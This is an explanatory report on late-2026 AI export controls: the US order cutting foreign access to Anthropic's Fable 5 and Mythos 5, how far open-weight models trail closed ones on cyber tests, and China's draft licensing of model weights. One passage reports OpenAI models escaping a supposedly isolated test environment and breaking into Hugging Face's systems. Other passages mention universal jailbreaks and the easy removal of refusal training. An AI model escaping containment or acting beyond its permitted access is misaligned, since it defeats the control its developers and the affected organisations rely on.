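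Fable 5 returned the next day, first on Anthropic's own website and programming services. Anthropic promised to restore access through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible. Its notice of 1 July listed both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as restored, but in mid-July the National Law Review still described Mythos 5 as limited to approved American institutions. These accounts can be reconciled because Commerce no longer required a licence, but Anthropic had never offered Mythos 5 to the public and was still arranging with the government to readmit its other partners, including foreign ones.

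### Was the danger great enough?

The case for the order begins with Anthropic's own view that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so a foreign intelligence service that defeated them completely would have something close to Mythos 5 for the price of a subscription. Anthropic also accepts that no provider can make its safeguards perfect and that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities.

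Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." Axios reported that the administration also claimed Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised its concerns.

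The Amazon report is weak support for a worldwide order. When Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, all of them produced the demonstration, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic had an obvious interest in its test result, but the government has not published the evaluation that Kessler mentioned, so outsiders cannot compare the two tests.

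The disagreement is partly about what should trigger a control. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* distinguishes two tests. Under an incremental-risk test, the government restricts a model only if the model adds materially to what an adversary can already do with other tools. On the published evidence, the bypass of Fable 5 would not justify a restriction under this test. Under a capability test, the government can restrict a model for having a sensitive ability, even if other models share it. This test would justify restricting Fable 5, along with almost every other frontier model.

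Nationality was also a poor guide to the danger. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one, and the restriction also applied to a British bank defending its network. The restriction was based on nationality because Commerce used export law, which gave it a quick way to act against foreign access.

### Why treating access as an export was new

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends privately to tell one company that a particular export needs a licence. BIS has sent such letters to Nvidia about chips for China. Lutnick cited two powers for the Anthropic letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence if there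 is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in countries such as China and Russia.

To apply these powers to a subscriber in France, Commerce has to treat the model as a controlled item and each use of it as an export. It also has to connect the subscriber to a military-intelligence risk. Lawyers have found problems with each of these steps.

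Mayer Brown considers this the first time Commerce has treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Earlier rules covered weights or source code. The statute defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, but in his letter Lutnick did not name the item that Fable 5 was needed for.

It is harder to say whether using a model exports it. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website when the letter went out. For foreign nationals inside the United States, the deemed-export rule requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release. People who use Fable 5 see only its answers, not its weights, architecture or code. Harvard Law Review accepts,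 however, that the direct access some Anthropic employees have to the weights probably is a release.

Commerce could reply that access gives away part of the technology, because users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard Law Review answers by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Engineers can work backwards from object code, the machine-readable form of a program, to something like its source code, though the process is slow and difficult. The regulations still do not treat giving object code to a foreign national in the United States as a deemed export. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should be treated more strictly.

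The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a single answer might instead be controlled technology, for instance if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. The provider clearly does release its answers to the user. This theory has a firmer basis in the regulations, but it would support a narrower order than Lutnick's letter, which restricted two whole models regardless of what users asked them.

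The worldwide scope is also hard to defend. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But section 744.22 is tied to particular countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it against every foreign person.

In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), the members of Congress also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that "is informed" letters do not need one. He may be right about such letters in general, but a letter that relies on section 4817 may still have to follow that section's steps.

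### How allies reacted

The shutdown came three days before G7 leaders met in Evian, France. Euronews (2026) described it as confirming an old European fear that Americans could switch off their most powerful technology at a moment's notice. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six governments were "quite annoyed and upset" that users outside the United States were treated differently.

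President Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the models might be dangerous, but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist", according to WOKV. His main argument was commercial. At a lunch with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, he warned that if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off ...", this would hurt economies that build on American AI. It would also hurt the American companies, because foreign customers would have less reason to rely on them.

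Macron also sought access for Europe through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The exemption of 26 June used the same phrase, but Anthropic described the exempted organisations as American. The controls ended for everyone four days later, so the allies regained access to Fable 5 but gained no assurance about the next model. Proposals to guarantee such access have followed.

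Access to Mythos 5 depended more on belonging to an American institution than on being a citizen of an allied country. Foreign nationals employed by approved American organisations could use the model from 26 June, while companies in allied countries had to wait.

### What had changed by December 2026

No court has decided whether access to a hosted model is an export. Legion dropped its lawsuit in July after the models became available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic never challenged the order in court. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process, which puts pressure on them to comply.

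The law firm Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, advises customers to cover this risk in their contracts. A contract can't keep a model running, but it could require the supplier to warn customers of a pending government order, reduce fees during a suspension and help them move to another model. Ordinary service agreements typically compensate for short outages and may allow termination after a long one, but the eighteen-day interruption fell between the two.

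In November BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. It requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. WilmerHale warns suppliers that they may also have to consider cases where a permitted customer rents the machines and uses them to provide AI models to a Chinese company. So although the rule does not list any model, this kind of hosted access could bring a data centre under it.

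The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had created an export classification for the weights of advanced closed models. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but the text was still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, although he relied on other powers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the new rule removed the classification when it took effect on 19 November.

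Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would authorise BIS to regulate remote use of controlled items. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the power. It has now claimed some of that power without waiting for Congress, over hosted models in the June letter and over rented computing in its November rule. The United States still has no published rule that shows foreign customers when access to a model will need a licence. China's draft controls treat hosted access differently.

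## What changes when a model can be downloaded?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in an evening. If Anthropic had published the weights three days before the Commerce Department's order, the order could have stopped further downloads from the company, but anyone who already had the file could have kept running it and making copies for others.

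### Why nobody can recall released weights

A user can run downloaded weights on their own hardware without connecting to the developer. Many developers distribute weights through Hugging Face, an American company with a website for sharing models. A government can order Hugging Face to delete a file, which makes the model harder to find. But this does not delete the copies people have already downloaded, and any of those can be copied again.

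Licences give developers only a little control over a model once it has been downloaded. According to SemiAnalysis, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the model. Moonshot AI chose a custom licence for Kimi K3, according to TechInformed. A developer with strict terms can sue a user who breaks them, but it must first identify the user.

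When people can download a model, its developer can see little of how they use it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards body NIST, evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 without using the company's service. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers. Z.ai could not refuse, watch the tests or change the model partway through, and it would have no more control over a criminal group that did the same.

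Most safeguards also stay with the developer, which can surround a hosted model with classifiers, monitor its use and ban customers. A downloaded model does keep its refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. But the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people who hold the weights can often undo this training easily.

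A developer also can no longer repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Every user of Fable 5 got Anthropic's new classifier when the model returned. Z.ai could publish a safer GLM, but users who preferred the old one could keep it.

### What the downloader still lacks

Someone who downloads a model gets the finished product without the means of making one. Because China's leading developers withhold their training data, users also cannot check what went into their models. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI goes further, requiring that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Foster notes that many companies claim openness on only some of these points, which critics call "open washing". He thinks even partly open models can spread technology, because other firms can learn from them and build on them more cheaply.

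Downloading a model does not give the user a right to later versions. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but offered Muse Spark, released in April 2026, only as a hosted service. Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus after publishing the weights of earlier Qwen models, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities. People who had downloaded the older models could keep using them but had to look elsewhere for something better. Some users benefit from a model that never changes. A hospital that has tested a model and set its alert thresholds does not want the provider to replace it without warning.

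Hardware is the main obstacle to running the largest models. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, gives the size of Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. If each one takes up 4 bits, a compact format that sacrifices some precision, the weights need 1,400 gigabytes of memory. That is about ten times the 141 gigabytes on Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip.

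2.8 trillion parameters × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes

1,400 gigabytes ÷ 141 gigabytes per chip = 9.9, so ten chips

Ten H200 chips can hold Kimi K3's weights, with about 10 gigabytes to spare. The model also needs working memory for each conversation, and it accepts up to a million tokens (word fragments) at once, so a useful service needs more chips. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights alone would need twenty. GLM-5.2 needs fewer chips. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives its size as 750 billion parameters, which would fit on six H200s at the 8 bits that CAISI used.

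Permission to download a model does not guarantee the ability to run it. A university with a single eight-chip server may lawfully download Kimi K3 but cannot fit it in the chips' memory. Taboga reports that even Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions because it could not serve the demand.

Someone without the chips can pay a hosting company to run the model. As with ordinary hosted access, the customer partly depends on the host, which can close the account, but the customer can take the same model to another host. Competition also limits the price. Taboga argues that the cost of renting chips set a ceiling on what anyone could charge for R1, an open-weight model that DeepSeek released in January 2025.

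Hardware also becomes less of an obstacle over time because smaller models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card reach the performance of frontier models within a year.

### Counting the users

According to Taboga, use of open-weight and Chinese models rose sharply in the eighteen months after R1, while use of closed models also kept growing. American companies responded partly by publishing weights of their own, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The share of the world's AI use that runs on downloaded models is harder to estimate because nobody can see all the copies.

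Hugging Face counts each model's downloads and its published derivatives (adapted versions). A single download may serve one student or a whole company, and an automated system may download the same file many times. A published derivative shows that someone adapted the model, but not that anyone uses the result. Versions that companies adapt privately don't appear in the count of derivatives.

OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models, counts the tokens each model processes, which is closer to real use. But its customers are developers who want to switch models easily, so they probably try new and cheap ones more often than other users do. The counts also exclude use by firms that run GLM-5.2 on their own machines or buy access directly from a model's developer.

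Token counts also make wordy models look more popular. On a standard set of tests, Kimi K3 produced about 130 million tokens, compared with 63 million for the median model, according to Taboga. Its measured use could therefore be about twice the median model's for the same work.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, the number of months it takes an open model to match a closed one.

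Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best models of any kind between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score for each model. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the comparisons. By this lenient standard, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 could count as having caught up with Google's older Gemini 3 Pro, even though Kimi scored 151.6 and Gemini scored 153.5. If Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been six months.

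In AISI's cybersecurity tests, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a longer simulated attack, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI summarises the lag as four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. That range understates the lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which AISI also tested, because in the long simulation DeepSeek fell short of a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier even when it came out.

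CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, using a method from school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and converted the abilities into points, with 400 points equal to a tenfold difference in the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times better odds on any given task.

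CAISI named the closed models with abilities similar to those of GLM-5.2. Their release dates imply that GLM-5.2 lags closed models by about six months overall and about four months in cybersecurity.

| Estimate by | Open-weight models | Abilities tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
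| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement. V4 Pro matched American models only two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and included some that are not public. V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 97% to 92% on one public mathematics test, but lost by 44% to 60% on a private programming test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern: open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

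Developers can tune their models to public tests, and Epoch accepts that this may make its own estimate of the lag too low. Some of the extra lag on private tests may arise because testers, to keep their questions secret, use outside hosts that run the models badly. CAISI avoided this problem by using its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier on a widely used index. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, while Fable 5, which was already on the market, scored 60. Closed models can pull ahead quickly when one company makes a large advance. AISI therefore warns that its estimate does not show whether open models will soon match the jump in cyber ability that it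 measured in two closed models in April 2026.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, so governments had some evidence before the release became irreversible.

The two institutes used two tests. The first measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on 41 tasks, each based on a real flaw in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The second is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

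| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser tasks with the most serious outcome, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network, of 10 attempts | 1 | Not reported | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The GLM-5.2 result in the row for the most serious browser outcome comes from The Decoder. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall on the browser tasks and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, so Kimi K3 was the stronger open model but still well behind the leading closed models. Kimi K3's one complete attack shows that it can break into a small, weakly protected network without human help, once someone has given it a way in. A real network would usually be harder, because the simulated one had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes also based Kimi K3's overall cyber rating on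 the browser test alone, so that rating is less certain than other models' ratings.

The institutes switched off the closed American models' system-level safeguards, such as classifiers, to measure the most that each model could do. Ordinary customers cannot get these versions. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The closed models are clearly more capable, but an attacker choosing between Kimi K3 and a closed model with its safeguards on may find a much smaller gap than the scores show.

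### Does openness spread resilience or harm?

Supporters of open release point to uses that hosted access does not allow. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines, because a downloaded model sends nothing back to its developer. Safety researchers can study the weights directly, as AISI does in some of its work. After the June order, open models also became a form of insurance. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recommends them to countries without a frontier developer, alongside negotiated guarantees of access and shared regional computing.

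Hugging Face relied on this kind of resilience in July 2026, when it used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against several OpenAI models that had broken into its systems. The models had escaped while OpenAI was testing them with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics within a week, which a hospital can't do.

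Opponents of open release argue that its benefits do not justify the risk of a mistake that nobody can correct. A provider that hosts its model can withdraw it after discovering a danger, but a developer cannot recall a model that others have downloaded. In October 2026 Epoch reported a real case of such a danger, in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

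Keeping a model closed does not prevent misuse. In 2025 a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's hosted coding agent to spy on roughly thirty organisations, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were closed too. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that much of the near-term risk comes from how people deploy and contain capable models. Still, Anthropic detected the spying campaign on its own service, whereas no provider would have been monitoring a downloaded model running on the group's own servers.

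AISI describes the months of lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become freely available. This time helps the companies that Anthropic admits to Mythos 5 more than a bank in Nairobi that has to wait. It is also more useful for protecting software, which people can repair, than for countering biological threats. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, although the test did not check whether the answers were correct.

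The case against release is therefore strongest for the first open model with a dangerous new ability. Once comparable weights are available, withholding another set prevents little harm and still deprives users of the benefits. This is a reason to review the most capable open models before release, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3, though their assessment did not give either government the power to stop Moonshot from releasing it.

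American policy has so far focused more on closed models. The lapsed export control on weights applied only to them, and the White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly excludes open ones. Most of the leading open-weight developers are now Chinese, so countries that use their models as a safeguard against US government action depend on China for the next version. In October the Chinese government proposed licences for exporting the most advanced weights.

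## When does China treat selling a model abroad as exporting it?

These licences are part of Announcement 48, which China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology issued on 16 October 2026. Under the questions and answers MOFCOM published with it, a Chinese company could let customers in Kenya use its most advanced model from a data centre in Beijing without exporting the technology, but would need a licence to put the model's weights on a server in Nairobi.

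### A draft list and a duty already in force

The announcement contains a draft, which may still change, and a registration duty that took effect immediately.

The draft would add 40 technologies to China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Companies could not export the prohibited technologies and would need a licence to export the restricted ones. Jincheng Tongda & Neal count six prohibitions and 17 restrictions among the AI entries. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (Akin, 2026) lists prohibitions that include AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and high-performance agents used in defence or core government systems. The restrictions include advanced general-purpose models, chip designs, computing clusters and AI-assisted discovery of software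 flaws. Whether some entries cover a model depends on the data used to train it.

In 2020, China added interactive AI interfaces and personalised recommendation technology to the catalogue, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its American business was sold. Both entries are still in the catalogue, according to Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* (2026). They cover particular uses of AI, whereas the draft also covers general-purpose models.

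The registration duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or lets it come under foreign ownership or control, as would have happened in Meta's attempted purchase of the start-up Manus. MOFCOM can add other cases. The company must state the recipient, the country, the technology, its purpose and the expected value, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). Exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October must also be registered. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

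Registering an export is different from getting a licence for it. MOFCOM says it wants to gauge demand for exporting these technologies and to guard against risks. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that required registration at the draft stage, and suggests the ministry is collecting data to help it decide what to license.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. No final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes a proposal, although the text may be older. Companies therefore have to register but do not yet need the new licences.

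### Which models count as advanced

The draft restricts the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model meets any of three tests. The table lists the models that ChinaTalk identified in October using Epoch AI's data.

| Test | Chinese models that meet it | How a developer could avoid or dispute it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute | No released model as of 20 October 2026 | Train with less compute, or challenge the estimate |
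| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Build the model slightly smaller |
| In the world's top ten | Depends on which ranking the ministry uses | Challenge the choice of ranking |

The compute threshold comes from the United States, where President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the AI Diffusion Rule and California's law on frontier developers all used the same number. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. Outsiders usually have to estimate a model's training compute, so a company near the threshold could dispute whether its model exceeded it.

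Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips than American ones and often save compute with a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on each token. A common rule of thumb shows how much this matters:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The name of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. To reach the threshold, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens:

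10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 95 billion) ≈ 175 trillion

If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active, about 7 trillion tokens would be enough to reach the compute threshold. A very large Chinese model can stay well below that threshold when only some of its parameters are active, so the test based on total parameters matters more in China.

Anyone who has the weights can count a model's parameters, so its size is hard to dispute. But laboratories choose how many parameters to use, and ChinaTalk points out that one could stay just below the 2 trillion limit, though this might reduce the model's performance. The limit will probably cover more models as they grow. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai already have models near or above 1 trillion parameters. Alibaba announced in September that it would develop models with 5 to 10 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control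 over key tech* (2026).

The top-ten test is the vaguest. A model could qualify through its overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or some other measure, and the draft does not name a ranking body. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, suggests the leaderboards of Artificial Analysis, Arena and OpenRouter. A cheap model could make OpenRouter's top ten by being popular with developers, even if it was months behind the frontier. A competitor's new release could also push a model out of the top ten and free it from the restriction.

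The two numerical thresholds will cover more models over time unless MOFCOM raises them, while the ranking test is limited to the top ten places in any single ranking. The ministry has promised to remove outdated technologies from the list as the field advances.

Summaries of the draft differ on whether these tests depend on training data. The Straits Times says the size and ranking tests apply to models trained on "important data", a legal category of sensitive information. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal and Colville both say a separate entry covers important data, so on their reading a model with 2 trillion parameters would be restricted whatever its training data. The law firm's reading is probably more reliable because the firm sets out which exceptions belong to which entry.

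### One model by four routes

Moonshot has already published Kimi K3's weights, so the planned exclusion for public technology would cover them. If Moonshot trained a successor with 3 trillion parameters, and the catalogue took effect as drafted before anyone outside the company had the weights, China's treatment of the new model would depend on how it went abroad.

| Route | What leaves China | Proposed treatment |
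|---|---|---|
| Hosted service from China | The model's answers | Not an export of the model's technology |
| Moonshot's own servers abroad | The weights, which Moonshot still controls | An export that could get an automatic licence |
| Licence to a foreign firm | The weights, which the customer can run itself | An export that needs a licence |
| Open release | The weights, for anyone to download | Automatic licence for the release; no control once public |

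**Hosted service from China.** MOFCOM asks whether restricted technology leaves China. A customer in Nairobi who sends requests to Beijing gets answers but no weights, so access through an API, an app or a website would fall outside the controls. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that Moonshot could still export controlled technology if it sent the customer restricted technical documents along with the service. MOFCOM's answer covers only restricted models, not those that the draft would prohibit from export.

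**Moonshot's own servers abroad.** If Moonshot copied the weights to a data centre it owned in Singapore, that would be an export even if no other company received them. The ministry considers this route relatively low-risk and offers automatic licences for it, but it refers specifically to a provider's "own" overseas cloud, so it is less clear what would happen if Moonshot rented the machines. The question already matters to Z.ai, which offers its models through Amazon's cloud service.

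**Licence to a foreign firm.** A bank in Brazil might pay Moonshot for the weights and run them on its own servers. The deal would be an export because the bank would gain the use of the technology, even though Moonshot would still own the intellectual property. None of the automatic-licence cases that the ministry lists for AI clearly fits an ordinary commercial sale. However, the ministry promises extra help with exports for technology sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so selling to a buyer in a member country might be easier.

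Moonshot could also publish the weights. The ministry says that with an automatic licence, the release could go ahead almost as soon as Moonshot reported it. The controls would then not apply to the published weights, but they could still restrict any training code Moonshot had kept private.

The draft would therefore make it easier for Moonshot to release the weights to everyone, including the Brazilian bank, than to sell them only to the bank. This is surprising for an export control, because open release is the only route that can't be reversed.

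The ministry would exempt "lightweight" models that run locally on equipment such as phones, but it has not defined the term, so Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies not to rely on a product's label. According to the Mondaq article, lawyers also disagree about whether each model update that makers of robots and industrial machines send to a machine abroad is a new export.

### What Beijing and Washington want to protect

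The American order of June 2026 treated access to a model as an export, whereas the Chinese draft would control the movement of the model's weights but would not restrict foreign customers from asking it questions.

The ministry's test also depends on place, whereas the American order depended on nationality. China's Export Control Law has a broader rule, which covers Chinese people and organisations supplying controlled items to foreigners as well as sending them abroad. But Akin notes that the catalogue belongs to a separate legal regime. Under the ministry's test, letting a foreign employee in Beijing work with restricted weights would probably not count as an export unless the technology then left China.

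The US government was mainly concerned about what foreigners, especially foreign military intelligence, might do with the model. MOFCOM also cites security and says that hackers could use AI to attack infrastructure and government systems. This risk explains the entries on malicious code but only weakly explains the restriction on large models, because a hacker abroad could still use a restricted model through its API or download it after an open release.

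ChinaTalk places the large-model entry among those that mainly protect intellectual property, and the draft for biomedicine has a similar purpose. Under that draft, a Chinese company could not sell a reusable gene-therapy platform abroad, but could license it or use it to serve foreign customers if it kept ownership, according to National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). In both industries, the government wants to keep the underlying technology in Chinese hands while companies earn money from it abroad.

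Protecting intellectual property does not fully explain the draft either, because open release gives the finished weights away. The government may be more worried about losing whole companies and their unpublished methods. *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, a defence of the controls in the state newspaper Global Times, criticises American investment rules for leading some funds to make Chinese companies leave the country entirely. It cites a leading AI video company that closed its Shenzhen entity and moved its staff and technology to the United States. A licence requirement would let Beijing stop such a move, and Moonshot could still publish its weights.

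Lian Jye Su of the consultancy Omdia told Báo Quảng Ninh, for its article *Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo*, that Beijing may also be reacting to Western demands for technological sovereignty. The ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no particular country. But until recently, additions to the catalogue mostly covered industries that China dominates, such as rare earths and battery materials, so adding general-purpose AI models is a substantial change, even if the procedure is familiar.

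### What companies did after the announcement

DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week. The news came from Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) called it an approval, but the Chinese wording quoted in 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* is weaker, describing the companies as having registered, released models openly and licensed them for use abroad. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) notes that the account named no model versions, destination countries or authorisation documents.

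MiniMax told Reuters that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some recent and upcoming models, according to 联合早报's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. This helps to show what the duty covers in practice, because the announcement's list of cases does not mention open release by name. An open licence does, however, authorise people abroad to use the model. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases and code shared within a corporate group.

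Judging by ChinaTalk's figures, neither company had released a model above the compute or parameter threshold. They may have registered because they expected a top-ten ranking or another entry in the draft to apply, because they had larger models on the way, or to be safe. If companies register out of caution, the ministry will learn about more models than the draft would restrict.

The registrations were a direct result of the announcement. Other decisions made before it may also have been responses to the plans, because companies knew about them much earlier. According to 聯合新聞網, officials began preparing the revision in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading companies. By July there were reports of talks about tiered controls on frontier models. Two lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng said that some of the AI criteria had changed since a draft several months earlier, partly in response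 to companies' concerns.

Timing alone proves little about whether the draft led Alibaba to keep a model's weights private. Alibaba had already offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a hosted service before the announcement, so it had commercial reasons to withhold weights. Another flagship without public weights would fit the same strategy. The draft might still have influenced the decision, but showing this would take evidence such as a cancelled release or a company statement.

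New open models have also kept appearing. On 29 November, unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026) described an open-weight model from China Telecom, trained on 8,192 Huawei chips. The model has 285 billion parameters, far below the 2 trillion threshold, so its release shows little about how the ministry would treat a larger one.

### Will Chinese developers stop publishing weights?

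The pessimistic reading is that the draft will lead to the end of China's open models. Alibaba's planned models would exceed the parameter threshold, and successors to DeepSeek's and Z.ai's current models might too. Every leading Chinese laboratory could then need a licence for its best model. The ministry could delay licences, attach conditions or stop granting them automatically. Even if it never refused one, companies might publish only their weaker models to avoid trouble. The cyber entries could also lead developers to remove useful security functions before an open release, because an automatic licence would not cover a prohibited model.

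But ChinaTalk notes that the controls also give companies a reason to publish large models before the final catalogue takes effect, because public technology is exempt. A run of open releases in late 2026 could therefore be a reaction to the controls and would not prove that publishing will remain easy.

On an optimistic reading, MOFCOM is building a licensing system that will not interfere with most releases. The ministry says that the great majority of AI technology will remain free to export, and it promises automatic licences for some cases, including open release. Open releases have also won Chinese companies users around the world, and the government would risk losing those users if it made the companies stop. Yuyuantantian argues that the ministry says more about what the controls exclude than about what they cover, and contrasts this with American technology blockades. It is a state-affiliated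 account defending state policy, but the exemption for hosted access does make the Chinese draft more permissive than the June order.

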